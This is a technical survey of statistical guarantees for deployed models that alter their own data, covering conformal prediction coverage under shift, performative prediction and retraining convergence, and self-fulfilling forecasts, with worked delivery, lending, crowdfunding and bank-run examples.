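# Feedback loops and performative shift: statistical guarantees for AI agents that change the data they face

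## Calibration data and the ways a deployed system can invalidate it

A statistical guarantee for an AI system is a proven limit on how often the system will be wrong. To calculate it before release, engineers normally set aside some cases whose true outcomes they know, measure the system's errors on them, and apply the result to the cases the system will meet in use. This assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones, but using the system can itself make them differ. For example, a traffic forecast changes where people drive, a purchasing agent decides which sellers it deals with, and a software agent that edits files starts its next task with the edited files.

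Conformal prediction is a good place to study the damage feedback does, because it assumes so little. The method, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a model's outputs into prediction sets that contain the true answer at a rate the user chooses. It works with any model, however poor, and with almost any kind of data. It only requires that old and new cases be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution doesn't depend on their order. Feedback tends to break this condition.

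### From held-out cases to a prediction set

Most people use split conformal prediction, which keeps the data for fitting the model separate from the data for setting the margin of error. Suppose a firm forecasts delivery times for restaurant meals. It fits a model f to one batch of past orders and then freezes it. It also picks a score function s(x, y), which gives a large number when the outcome y looks unusual for the input x. For numerical outcomes the common choice is the size of the error, |y − f(x)|. The firm then computes the score for each of n other past orders that it didn't use to fit the model. These orders, with their known delivery times, are the calibration data.

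The user also picks α, the rate of misses they can tolerate, so the target is 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the threshold q̂ as the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where the brackets mean "round up". For a new input x, the prediction set holds every outcome y whose score s(x, y) is at most q̂. When the score is the error, this set is the interval f(x) ± q̂.

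Say the firm has nine calibration orders, with errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20 minutes, and wants 80% of its intervals to contain the actual time. Then (1 − α)(n + 1) = 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the firm uses the eighth smallest error, which is 12 minutes. If the model forecasts 30 minutes for the next order, the firm quotes 18 to 42 minutes.

Other scores give sets of other shapes. For a classifier, the score can be the negative of the model's estimated probability for a label, and the set then contains every label whose estimated probability is above some threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. A bad score or a bad model makes the sets too large to be useful, but it does not make them miss more often than α.

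### Why the set covers the true outcome

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true outcome. The proof that coverage is at least 1 − α requires exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration cases and the new case is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool.

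The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, the score of the new case at its true (still unknown) outcome is Sₙ₊₁, and k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.

1. The set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score.
2. That happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, since adding Sₙ₊₁ to the list moves only the scores above it.
3. By exchangeability, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. The probability is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. (Ties can only raise it.)

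In the delivery example, the new order's error is equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest, and so on. The interval fails only if that error is one of the two largest, so coverage is exactly 80%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives much the same argument and adds that, without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

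These steps do not require the model to be accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that once the predictor is fixed, the guarantee rests on the exchangeability of the scores, so the calibration scores must represent those the predictor will meet in deployment. This is useful while conditions are stable, because the guarantee then holds even for a poor model. However, if conditions change so that the scores are no longer exchangeable, the proof fails even for a better model.

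A small calibration set limits the coverage a firm can usefully ask for. If the firm keeps its nine orders but asks for 95% coverage, the threshold should be the tenth-smallest score, because 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 rounds up to 10. There are only nine scores, so by convention the threshold becomes infinite. The resulting set contains every possible delivery time, which meets the coverage target but is useless. For coverage 1 − α, the set is non-trivial only if (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or equivalently n ≥ 1/α − 1. The minimum is 9 cases for a 90% target, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. At this minimum, the threshold is the largest score in the sample, so a single freak order sets the width of every later interval. A guarantee against rare errors therefore requires many labelled cases, all gathered under the conditions in which the system will run.

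### What coverage averages over

The 80% in the example is an average over both the draw of calibration orders and new orders. A different sample of nine orders would have given the firm a different threshold and with it a different long-run success rate. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage varies across calibration samples according to a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2), provided (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number. With nine orders and an 80% target, the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, and about one sample in five gives a threshold that covers fewer than 70% of future orders. With 999 orders, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

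More calibration data does not make coverage even across cases. Suppose a larger firm sets its threshold for 90% coverage, and its intervals cover 95% of city orders but only 70% of suburban ones, where traffic is harder to predict. If 80% of orders come from the city, average coverage is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%, which meets the firm's target. The firm may not notice the shortfall in the suburbs until the proportion of suburban orders changes and the average moves away from 90%.

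### How far coverage can fall when the data change

Suppose now that the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case comes from another. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Coverage falls by at most this distance. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove it for the case where the deployed model itself is what separates the two distributions, though the proof works for any cause. Fix a calibration sample. The pairs (x, y) that the resulting prediction sets cover form one particular event, and the probability of a single event cannot differ between the distributions by more than the largest gap over all events. Averaging over calibration samples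 gives

coverage on the new distribution ≥ 1 − α − TV(new, old).

With a 90% target and a distance of 0.05, coverage is at least 85%. It can fall to 85% if the shift moves all of its probability from cases the sets cover to cases they miss.

The loss is usually smaller than the bound allows, and coverage may even rise. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage falls below the target when more cases come from a group with high scores, and rises above it when more come from a group with low scores. If the delivery firm's city share drops from 80% to 40%, the total variation distance is 0.4, so the bound guarantees only 50% coverage. Actual coverage is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. The bound is loose here because it holds for any event, while the intervals' coverage differs by only 25 points between the two groups.

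Barber and colleagues narrow this gap by measuring distance between the scores rather than between the full data. A case may have hundreds of features, but its score is one number, so drift in features that the model ignores does not increase the distance. They also drop the simple bound's requirement that the new case be independent of the calibration sample, which an agent violates when it chooses its next case based on past data. Their bound makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the cases. For each of the n calibration cases, they take the total variation distance between the distributions of the sequence of scores before and after that case is swapped with the new one. The loss of coverage is at most the sum of these distances divided by n + 1. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases.

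The bounds turn a known limit on the shift into a limit on the loss, but an engineer cannot learn the size of the shift from them or from the old calibration data. When the system causes the shift, finding a limit on its size is most of the work.

### What changes, and what causes the change

A distribution of cases combines how often each kind of input appears with how the outcome depends on the input. Covariate shift changes only the mix of inputs, while concept shift changes how the outcome depends on the input, so the same input now leads to different outcomes than before.

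A change in the mix of inputs can lower coverage on its own. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 records of the noise that NASA airfoils make. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the records, calibrated on another quarter for 90% coverage, and tested on the remaining half. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 90.2%. They then resampled the test records so that certain combinations of frequency and air-flow conditions turned up more often, without changing any record's outcome. Coverage dropped to 82.2% because the regression's errors varied with the inputs, as the delivery firm's errors do between city and suburb.

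Covariate shift is easier to correct than concept shift because inputs are visible before outcomes arrive. With enough unlabelled new inputs, an engineer can estimate how the frequency of each kind has changed and weight the matching calibration cases accordingly, as in weighted conformal prediction. Correcting for concept shift generally requires outcomes observed under the new relation. An engineer can collect these in a fresh calibration set or use them to adjust the threshold as misses occur, as online conformal methods do.

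The cause of a shift matters as much as its kind. Barber and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction on records of Australian electricity use, and its coverage fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch. The forecasts were run on old records, so they could not have affected demand. An engineer can look for this kind of drift in the logs before release, because it would have happened with or without the model.

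Performative shift, the change in data caused by deploying the model itself, cannot appear in data collected before deployment. Recalibrating afterwards may not solve the problem either, because a new threshold or model can alter behaviour and so change the data again. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that when the system's own selection of cases produces the shift, its designers know the selection rule. They can therefore calculate the change, whereas they would have to guess at a drift from outside the system.

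A lending example from Mahrous and Di Pietro shows how a system can cause concept shift without changing the inputs. A bank lends to every applicant whose credit score reaches a cutoff. The loan itself changes the chance of repayment by λ, which is positive if the cash tides the borrower over and negative if the extra debt is too much. Moving the cutoff leaves the applicants and their scores unchanged, but it changes the chance of repayment for those between the old cutoff and the new one. The total variation distance between the distributions before and after the move is at most the size of λ times the share of applicants in that band. If a loan shifts repayment by 10 percentage points and a fifth of applicants lie in the band, the distance is at most 0.02, so a 90% guarantee can lose no more than two percentage points.

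### Three channels of feedback

A deployed system can change its own data in three ways: its predictions affect what happens, it selects which cases it encounters, and its actions have lasting effects.

People can react to a prediction in ways that change the outcome. A navigation app forecasts ten minutes for a quiet back road, enough drivers take the advice, and the road now takes twenty-five. This is concept shift, because the road, hour and weather used in the forecast are the same as on any calibration day but the travel time is different. People may also change the inputs. If a bank's classifier favours applicants with few credit cards, an applicant may close two of hers the week before she applies. This changes the mix of inputs, and if closing the cards made her no likelier to repay, it also changes the relation between the number of cards and repayment.

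An agent that chooses its own cases can invalidate its calibration data even if nobody reacts to it. For example, an assistant that books hotels might search thousands of listings for the best predicted stay at the lowest price. The listings it picks are rare among the ordinary bookings in the calibration data, even though the hotels have not changed. Prinster and colleagues describe this as feedback covariate shift. Unlike in ordinary covariate shift, the new mix of inputs depends on the particular calibration data drawn, because the agent uses earlier data to pick the next input. The relationship between inputs and outcomes stays fixed, but the shifts can build up from one choice to the next.

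Lasting traces of an agent's actions are discussed less often in this literature. Suppose an office assistant renames and merges files in a shared folder on Monday, and on Tuesday somebody asks it to find the March invoice. It now has to search a folder that it has partly reorganized, so the task differs from what it would have been, even though the assistant's model has not changed and the person asking has not reacted to anything. The nearest formal treatment is a 2022 extension of the theory of performative shift that takes into account the history of deployed models as well as the current one. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) cites this extension.

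The past can influence the future without ruining exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the classic example of Pólya's urn, which starts with one red and one blue marble. Each time you draw a marble at random, you put it back along with another of the same colour. Every draw permanently changes the urn, but red then blue has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does blue then red. The same symmetry holds for longer sequences. Exchangeability depends on whether the past affects calibration cases and new cases alike. For the office assistant it does not, because the calibration tasks used folders it had never touched, while every task in deployment after the first may start from a folder it has already rearranged.

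## Performative prediction: models that change the distribution they are fitted to

Long before machine learning existed, economists worried about forecasts that change their own outcomes. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not succeed, because any authoritative published forecast would alter the activity it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast still comes true after people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts this history and notes that machine learning until recently treated its data as something no model could affect.

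*Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), an earlier paper with the same main title, introduced the framework that drops this assumption. Engineers can use the framework to specify how a population responds to a model, and then study what happens when they keep refitting the model to data it has already influenced.

### The distribution map and the performative risk

The distribution map D takes a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying that model. Ordinary supervised learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the basic version of the map has no memory, meaning that the population reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed.

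Suppose a crowdfunding site's model is a single number θ, the forecast probability that a campaign will reach its goal, and the site shows donors this same number for every new campaign. Donors prefer to back campaigns they expect to succeed, so a campaign succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ. The success rate rises from 30% if the site posts θ = 0 to 80% if it posts θ = 1.

The site scores its forecast by squared loss, (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When a fraction p of campaigns succeed, the average loss is

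p(1 − p) + (p − θ)².

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the campaigns are, and it is largest when half of them succeed. The term (p − θ)² is the penalty for posting a number that differs from the true frequency.

The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the distribution that the model itself causes. For the site, the formula above expands to p − 2pθ + θ². When we substitute p = 0.3 + 0.5θ, the θ² terms cancel, and the performative risk is 0.30 − 0.10θ.

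### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues define two things that a designer might aim for. A performatively stable model θ_PS has the lowest loss of any model on the distribution that θ_PS brings about:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)).

A performatively optimal model θ_PO has the lowest loss when each model is judged on its own distribution:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ)).

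The formulas differ only in the data used to compare models. The stability formula evaluates every candidate on the fixed distribution D(θ_PS), while the optimality formula evaluates each candidate on the distribution that candidate would produce.

For a fixed success rate p, the best forecast under squared loss is p. The stable forecast therefore solves θ = 0.3 + 0.5θ, which gives 0.6. When the site posts 60%, 60% of campaigns succeed and the loss is 0.24. But the performative risk, 0.30 − 0.10θ, falls as θ rises, so the optimal forecast is 1.

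| Posted forecast θ | True success rate p | Unpredictability p(1 − p) | Penalty (p − θ)² | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 (optimal) | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

At the optimum, the site tells donors that every campaign will succeed, though a fifth of them fail. The overstatement adds 0.04 to the loss. But it also raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, which makes outcomes less variable and reduces the loss by 0.08. A forecaster can thus get the lowest loss by making outcomes easier to predict, even if its forecast is plainly wrong.

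### Why retraining converges

The usual response to a shift in the data is to collect new data and refit. In the idealized form of this process, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, one deploys θ_t, observes D(θ_t), and chooses as θ_{t+1} the model with the lowest loss on D(θ_t). If the crowdfunding site first posts 0, 30% of campaigns succeed, so it next posts 0.3. Then 45% succeed, so it posts 0.45, then 0.525, and so on towards 0.6.

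Their main theorem gives conditions under which this always works. They measure shifts by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation distance, it depends on how far outcomes move. If a firm's delivery times are all whole numbers of minutes and every delivery then takes one second longer, the Wasserstein distance is one second, while the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

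The conditions are these:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, meaning that the Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε‖θ − φ‖ for any two models θ and φ.
- The loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the model changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data (and, in the original version, in the model).
- The loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning that as a function of the model it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction.

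If εβ/γ is below 1, exactly one stable model exists, and after k rounds of retraining, the retrained model's distance from it is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance.

The proof compares the results of deploying two models, θ and φ. G(θ) denotes the model that retraining produces when θ is deployed.

1. By sensitivity, the two resulting datasets differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. By smoothness, the average gradient at any candidate model differs between the datasets by at most β times that amount.
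3. Retraining looks for the point where the average gradient is zero (or for the best point on the boundary of the allowed range). Because the loss curves by at least γ, a change of size g in the gradient moves this point by at most g/γ.

Together these give ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖. When εβ/γ < 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged, and that every sequence of retrained models converges to it.

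For the crowdfunding site, ε is 0.5 because changing the forecast changes the success rate by half as much. The gradient of the loss is 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2. The factor is therefore 0.5, and the distance to the stable forecast does halve every round: 0.6, 0.3, 0.15, 0.075.

### What happens when a condition fails

Suppose instead that donors turn away from campaigns that look safe, so that a campaign succeeds with probability 1 − θ. Then ε and the factor εβ/γ are both 1, just outside the theorem's range. A forecast of 0.5 is still stable, but retraining from 0 never reaches it. When the site posts 0, every campaign succeeds, so it posts 1 next. Every campaign then fails, and the site posts 0 again.

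Retraining can also fail when the population hardly reacts. Perdomo and colleagues prove this with the loss βyθ, where θ ranges from −1 to 1 and the outcome is always y = εθ. The only stable model is 0. For a fixed y, the loss is a straight line in θ, and a sloping line is always lowest at one end. If the current model is even slightly positive, retraining therefore jumps to −1, then to 1, and alternates between them forever. This happens for any ε above zero. A loss without strong convexity normally just slows training in ordinary machine learning, but here it can prevent retraining from ever settling.

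The same paper includes a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people from a public dataset. Simulated applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. A repeatedly retrained logistic regression settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but kept oscillating when they could change a lot. A version that took only one gradient step per round also settled for small ε, although none of those runs met the theorem's condition for it, so the condition is stricter than necessary in some cases. Because the applicants' reactions came from a formula, the simulation does not show how large ε is for real borrowers.

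How often the model is redeployed also affects how fast it converges. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing the model after every update (a greedy schedule) with collecting more and more data between releases (a lazy schedule). The lazy schedule needs fewer releases but more data in total. It converges faster when the population reacts strongly to the model, while the greedy schedule does well when reactions are weak.

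### What a stable model can miss

An engineer can easily check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, refitting, and seeing whether the model changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data that such a model brings about give no reason to change it. At 0.6, the crowdfunding site's forecast is perfectly calibrated, and the data give no sign that another forecast would do better. If the site started at the optimal forecast of 1, retraining would move the forecast to 0.8, 0.7 and then 0.65, raising the loss from 0.20 to 0.22, 0.23 and then 0.235.

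Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, a stable model and an optimal model are at most 2Lε/γ apart. For the site, L is 1, which gives a limit of 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. Forecasts only run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.5 rules out very little. The limit is more useful when ε is small.

With a slightly stronger reaction, the stable forecast can be the worst one available. Let the success rate be 0.2 + 0.6θ. Then εβ/γ is 0.6, so the theorem applies and retraining converges to 0.5. But the performative risk is 0.2 + 0.2θ − 0.2θ², which is highest at 0.5. Retraining therefore leads the site to the forecast at which its campaigns are hardest to predict, with a risk of 0.25 compared with 0.20 at either 0 or 1.

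To find the optimum, an engineer needs to know about distributions that no deployed model has yet produced. Trying every model would be impractical, but observing one distribution already narrows the search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues that scores every candidate on the data at hand and then allows for the shift each could cause. While the site posts 0.6, it can calculate that a forecast of 0 would have a loss of 0.60 on current campaigns. Posting 0 would shift the success rate by at most 0.3, so the loss after deployment would be at least 0.30. The current loss is 0.24, so the site can rule out 0 without trying it. A forecast of 1 would have a loss of 0.40 on current campaigns and could shift the success rate by up to 0.2. Its loss after deployment could therefore be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60, and the site has to try it to find out whether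 it improves on 0.24.

Another approach is to test small changes. If the site posts 0.65 for half its campaigns and 0.55 for the other half, it will measure losses of 0.235 and 0.245 and learn that the higher forecast does better, as long as donors to one half don't react to the forecasts for the other. An ordinary split test can therefore lead a firm to the exaggerated forecast even if nobody intends to mislead donors. For the 0.2 + 0.6θ population, the same test around 0.5 would show no difference between the halves, because raising and lowering the forecast reduce the loss equally.

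### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways a model can reach a low performative risk. If φ is the model currently in use and θ is its replacement, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning lowers Risk(θ, D(φ)) by fitting the current data distribution, while steering lowers the bracketed difference by moving the data to a distribution on which θ does better.

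When the crowdfunding site first retrains, its forecast moves from 0 to 0.3 and its loss on existing data falls from 0.30 to 0.21, which is the gain from learning. Deployment then raises the success rate from 30% to 45%. Because this is closer to an even chance, the loss rises to 0.27. The bracketed term is +0.06, so the shift cancels two-thirds of the gain. If the forecast instead moves from 0.6 to 1, the loss on existing data rises from 0.24 to 0.40, and any standard validation test would reject the new forecast. After deployment, however, the loss is 0.20, because steering contributes −0.20.

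The identity holds for any loss and any population, so it can't be used alone to measure how much steering occurs in practice. It does explain why a low error rate after deployment is ambiguous evidence. A video platform whose click predictions improve may have learned what its users like, or it may have moved them towards videos whose clicks are easier to predict. The platform can't distinguish these from error rates alone, and would need to know how its users would behave under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner link the capacity to steer with market power, since a firm with few users cannot change the data much.

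### Stability without a continuous response

The retraining theorem assumes that small changes in the model have small effects. Many institutions violate this assumption by acting on a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can decide whether a student gets help. The actual graduation rate jumps at the threshold.

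In such cases a stable model may not exist. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 when the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. No forecast matches the outcome it produces, and a model retrained on the latest data alternates between forecasting 0 and 1, with the maximum possible error each time. Even when the response is continuous, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard in general once εβ/γ exceeds 1. This means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

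Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both difficulties by letting the institution pick at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. A learner's regret is its total loss over T rounds minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round tends to zero. They prove that if the learner runs such an algorithm and then draws uniformly from the T models it deployed, the resulting mixture is stable up to an expected error of regret divided by T. This result holds for any distribution map.

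This works because no-regret algorithms already cope with an opponent who sees the current model and then chooses the worst possible data. A population that reacts to the model is no worse than that. Results about the observed outcomes extend to the distributions behind them because each outcome is drawn from the distribution produced by the model in use at the time, and the sampling errors average out.

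In the cutoff example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest makes the forecasts converge to 1/2, where the loss is 1/4 instead of 1. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. With squared loss on forecasts between 0 and 1, Farina and Perdomo's bound implies that the mixture is within (1 + log T)/T of stability on average after T rounds with one observation each. That is about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. Earlier finite-sample results for retraining required an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

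The result ensures that the feedback loop settles down under far weaker conditions, but the mixture, like other stable models, may still perform poorly. In the cutoff example it also approaches the optimum, but Farina and Perdomo note that this is not true in general. On the crowdfunding site, retraining on all past campaigns still leads to 0.6 and a loss of 0.24.

### When part of the shift comes from outside

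Real data also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of an ageing population changing a hospital's mix of patients.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine such drift with performative shift. In round t the data come from

(1 − w_t) D(θ) + w_t P_t,

where P_t is an external distribution that the model cannot affect and w_t is its share of the data. The stable model can now change from round to round, so they ask whether retraining keeps up with it.

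The external share weakens the feedback by lowering the contraction factor from εβ/γ to (1 − w_t)εβ/γ. Retraining may therefore still be a contraction when the population reacts too strongly for the original theorem, if enough of the data come from people who never see the predictions. But if the external part drifts, the stable model moves too. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable model moves.

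Suppose half of the crowdfunding site's data come from a partner site that shows no forecasts, where 20% of campaigns succeed. The overall success rate is then 0.25 + 0.25θ. The stable forecast is 1/3, and each round of retraining closes three-quarters of the gap to it instead of half. If the partner's success rate jumps to 60%, the stable forecast rises to 0.6, and the site has to retrain to reach it. The partner's data also remove the incentive to exaggerate. When the partner's success rate is 20%, the optimal forecast is 0.25 rather than 1, because overstating the odds no longer sways enough donors to offset the error it adds.

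Lee and Zrnic tested retraining on simulated data based on credit records of 30,000 people. When they redrew the external group at random each round, retraining did better if that group's share shrank quickly. When the external group stayed fixed, retraining did better the larger its share was, and best when it made up all of the data. So it helps an engineer to know both how large the outside influence is and how stable it is. As in the earlier credit simulation, a formula determined how people reacted to the model.

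### Changing a population and learning from it

The results so far mostly assume that the institution observes the whole population it affects. More often, it tries a model on a sample of people before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model fitted to such a sample performs on the wider population when the sample, the population or both react to the model.

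They find a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. If up to m of the n people in the sample change in response to predictions in any round, the upper bound on the model's excess loss contains a term that grows with m/n. A larger sample does not shrink this term if the same share of people react. Repeated retraining can increase it, and the growth is exponential in the number of rounds when the population is sensitive enough. In the worst case covered by their analysis of full rollout, people in the sample act as predicted, so the model looks excellent in the trial, while the wider population does the opposite. For a navigation app, this would mean that trial users in San Francisco follow its forecasts while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite.

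Their case study uses German labour-market records. Many employment services predict who is likely to stay unemployed and offer job training to those at highest risk. If the training works, it makes the predictions wrong. The researchers took 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and found that 1,816 of them, or 3%, had at least one changed feature 14 days later. They then calculated, with 95% confidence, that a retrained model's logistic loss would be at most 0.30 higher on the whole population than on its own training data. The limited sample size accounts for 0.01 of this bound, and the 3% whose features changed account for 0.29.

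A gap of 0.30 is large, since a forecast of 50% for everybody has a logistic loss of only 0.69. But it is an upper limit that must hold for almost any kind of reaction, so the real gap may be much smaller. The study also lacked historical records of predictions, so nobody can say how many of the 1,816 changes a model would have caused. Rodemann and colleagues call the study an illustration rather than an application.

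In a second exercise with 41,585 job seekers, Rodemann and colleagues simulated giving training to the riskiest 1% to 50% and assumed that everyone who received it found work. The guarantee on the simulated agency's predictions weakened as it trained more people. An employment service would presumably accept this, since it exists to get people into work. To keep the guarantee as tight as possible, they suggest using the model fitted before anybody reacted, and using the later, altered samples only to estimate how many people react. This estimate carries over to the population only if people there react about as often as those in the trial, which is doubtful when the trial covers a single region.

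## Forecasts that influence the outcomes they forecast

The crowdfunding site's stable forecast comes true because it already allows for the donors' reaction. Social scientists studied such forecasts long before anyone retrained a model. A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicts, and a self-defeating one helps prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, doctors may arrange follow-up care that keeps her at home.

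### Why some forecast usually comes true

The reply to Morgenstern by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and by Herbert Simon rests on a short argument about continuity. Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and that once depositors have read it, the actual probability is f(p). The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one such forecast exists:

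1. At p = 0, the actual probability cannot be below the forecast, so f(p) − p is zero or positive.
2. At p = 1, the actual probability cannot be above the forecast, so f(p) − p is zero or negative.
3. A continuous function cannot get from positive to negative without passing through zero, and where it is zero, the forecast comes true.

With more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then replaces step 3, because any continuous map from the set of such lists to itself leaves at least one list unchanged.

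The argument requires a continuous response, and it doesn't show the newspaper how to find the forecast. Economists also disagreed about how widely the result applies. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) still argued that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version.

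There may also be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, where

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the bank's actual probability of failure equals the forecast. Suppose the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to the latest actual probability. If it starts at 55%, the forecast moves to 53.8% and eventually falls to 10%. If it starts at 65%, the forecast moves to 66.0% and eventually rises to 90%. The same bank therefore ends up with a 10% or 90% chance of failure, depending on the newspaper's first forecast.

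Suppose instead that the bank fails with probability 0.9 if the forecast is at least 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. This response is discontinuous, so the argument from continuity does not apply, but forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both still self-consistent. If the newspaper covers 100 such banks, about 10 fail when it forecasts 10% for each, and about 90 fail when it forecasts 90%. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an average squared loss of 0.09. An auditor who checked only accuracy would therefore have no reason to prefer the 10% forecasts, even though they lead to about 80 fewer failures.

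### When no single forecast comes true

A regulator might instead rescue banks that look weak, so that a bank fails with probability 0.1 if its forecast probability of failure is at least 0.5, and with probability 0.9 otherwise. No forecast is then self-consistent, because any forecast below 0.5 leads to a failure probability of 0.9, and any other forecast leads to 0.1.

David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting rule stays calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. The earlier cutoff example shows why. In it, an event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5, so forecasts below 0.5 are always too low and all others are too high. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this failure by randomising, as long as the outcome does not depend on the forecast she draws.

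When a forecast is published, the outcome depends on the number printed, because the regulator reads it. Randomising then achieves only a coarser kind of calibration. Suppose the newspaper tosses a coin for each bank and prints 49% or 51%. Banks given 49% fail nine times in ten and banks given 51% fail one time in ten, so half of the banks fail overall. An auditor who rounds forecasts to the nearest ten per cent sees only 50% forecasts and a 50% failure rate, and concludes that the newspaper is calibrated.

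A reader who rounds the forecasts in the same way learns nothing about which banks will fail. Readers can learn a great deal about this from the last digit, but only if they ignore what the numbers mean, because the banks with the lower forecast are the ones in danger.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, makes this weaker standard precise. A test is a function c(p) of the forecast, and a forecaster passes if the average of c(p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the newspaper forecasts 0.5 − a or 0.5 + a with equal probability, this average is

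½(0.4 + a)[c(0.5 − a) − c(0.5 + a)].

If the test is continuous, the bracketed term shrinks to zero as the two forecasts get closer to each other, so only a test whose value jumps between them can expose the newspaper.

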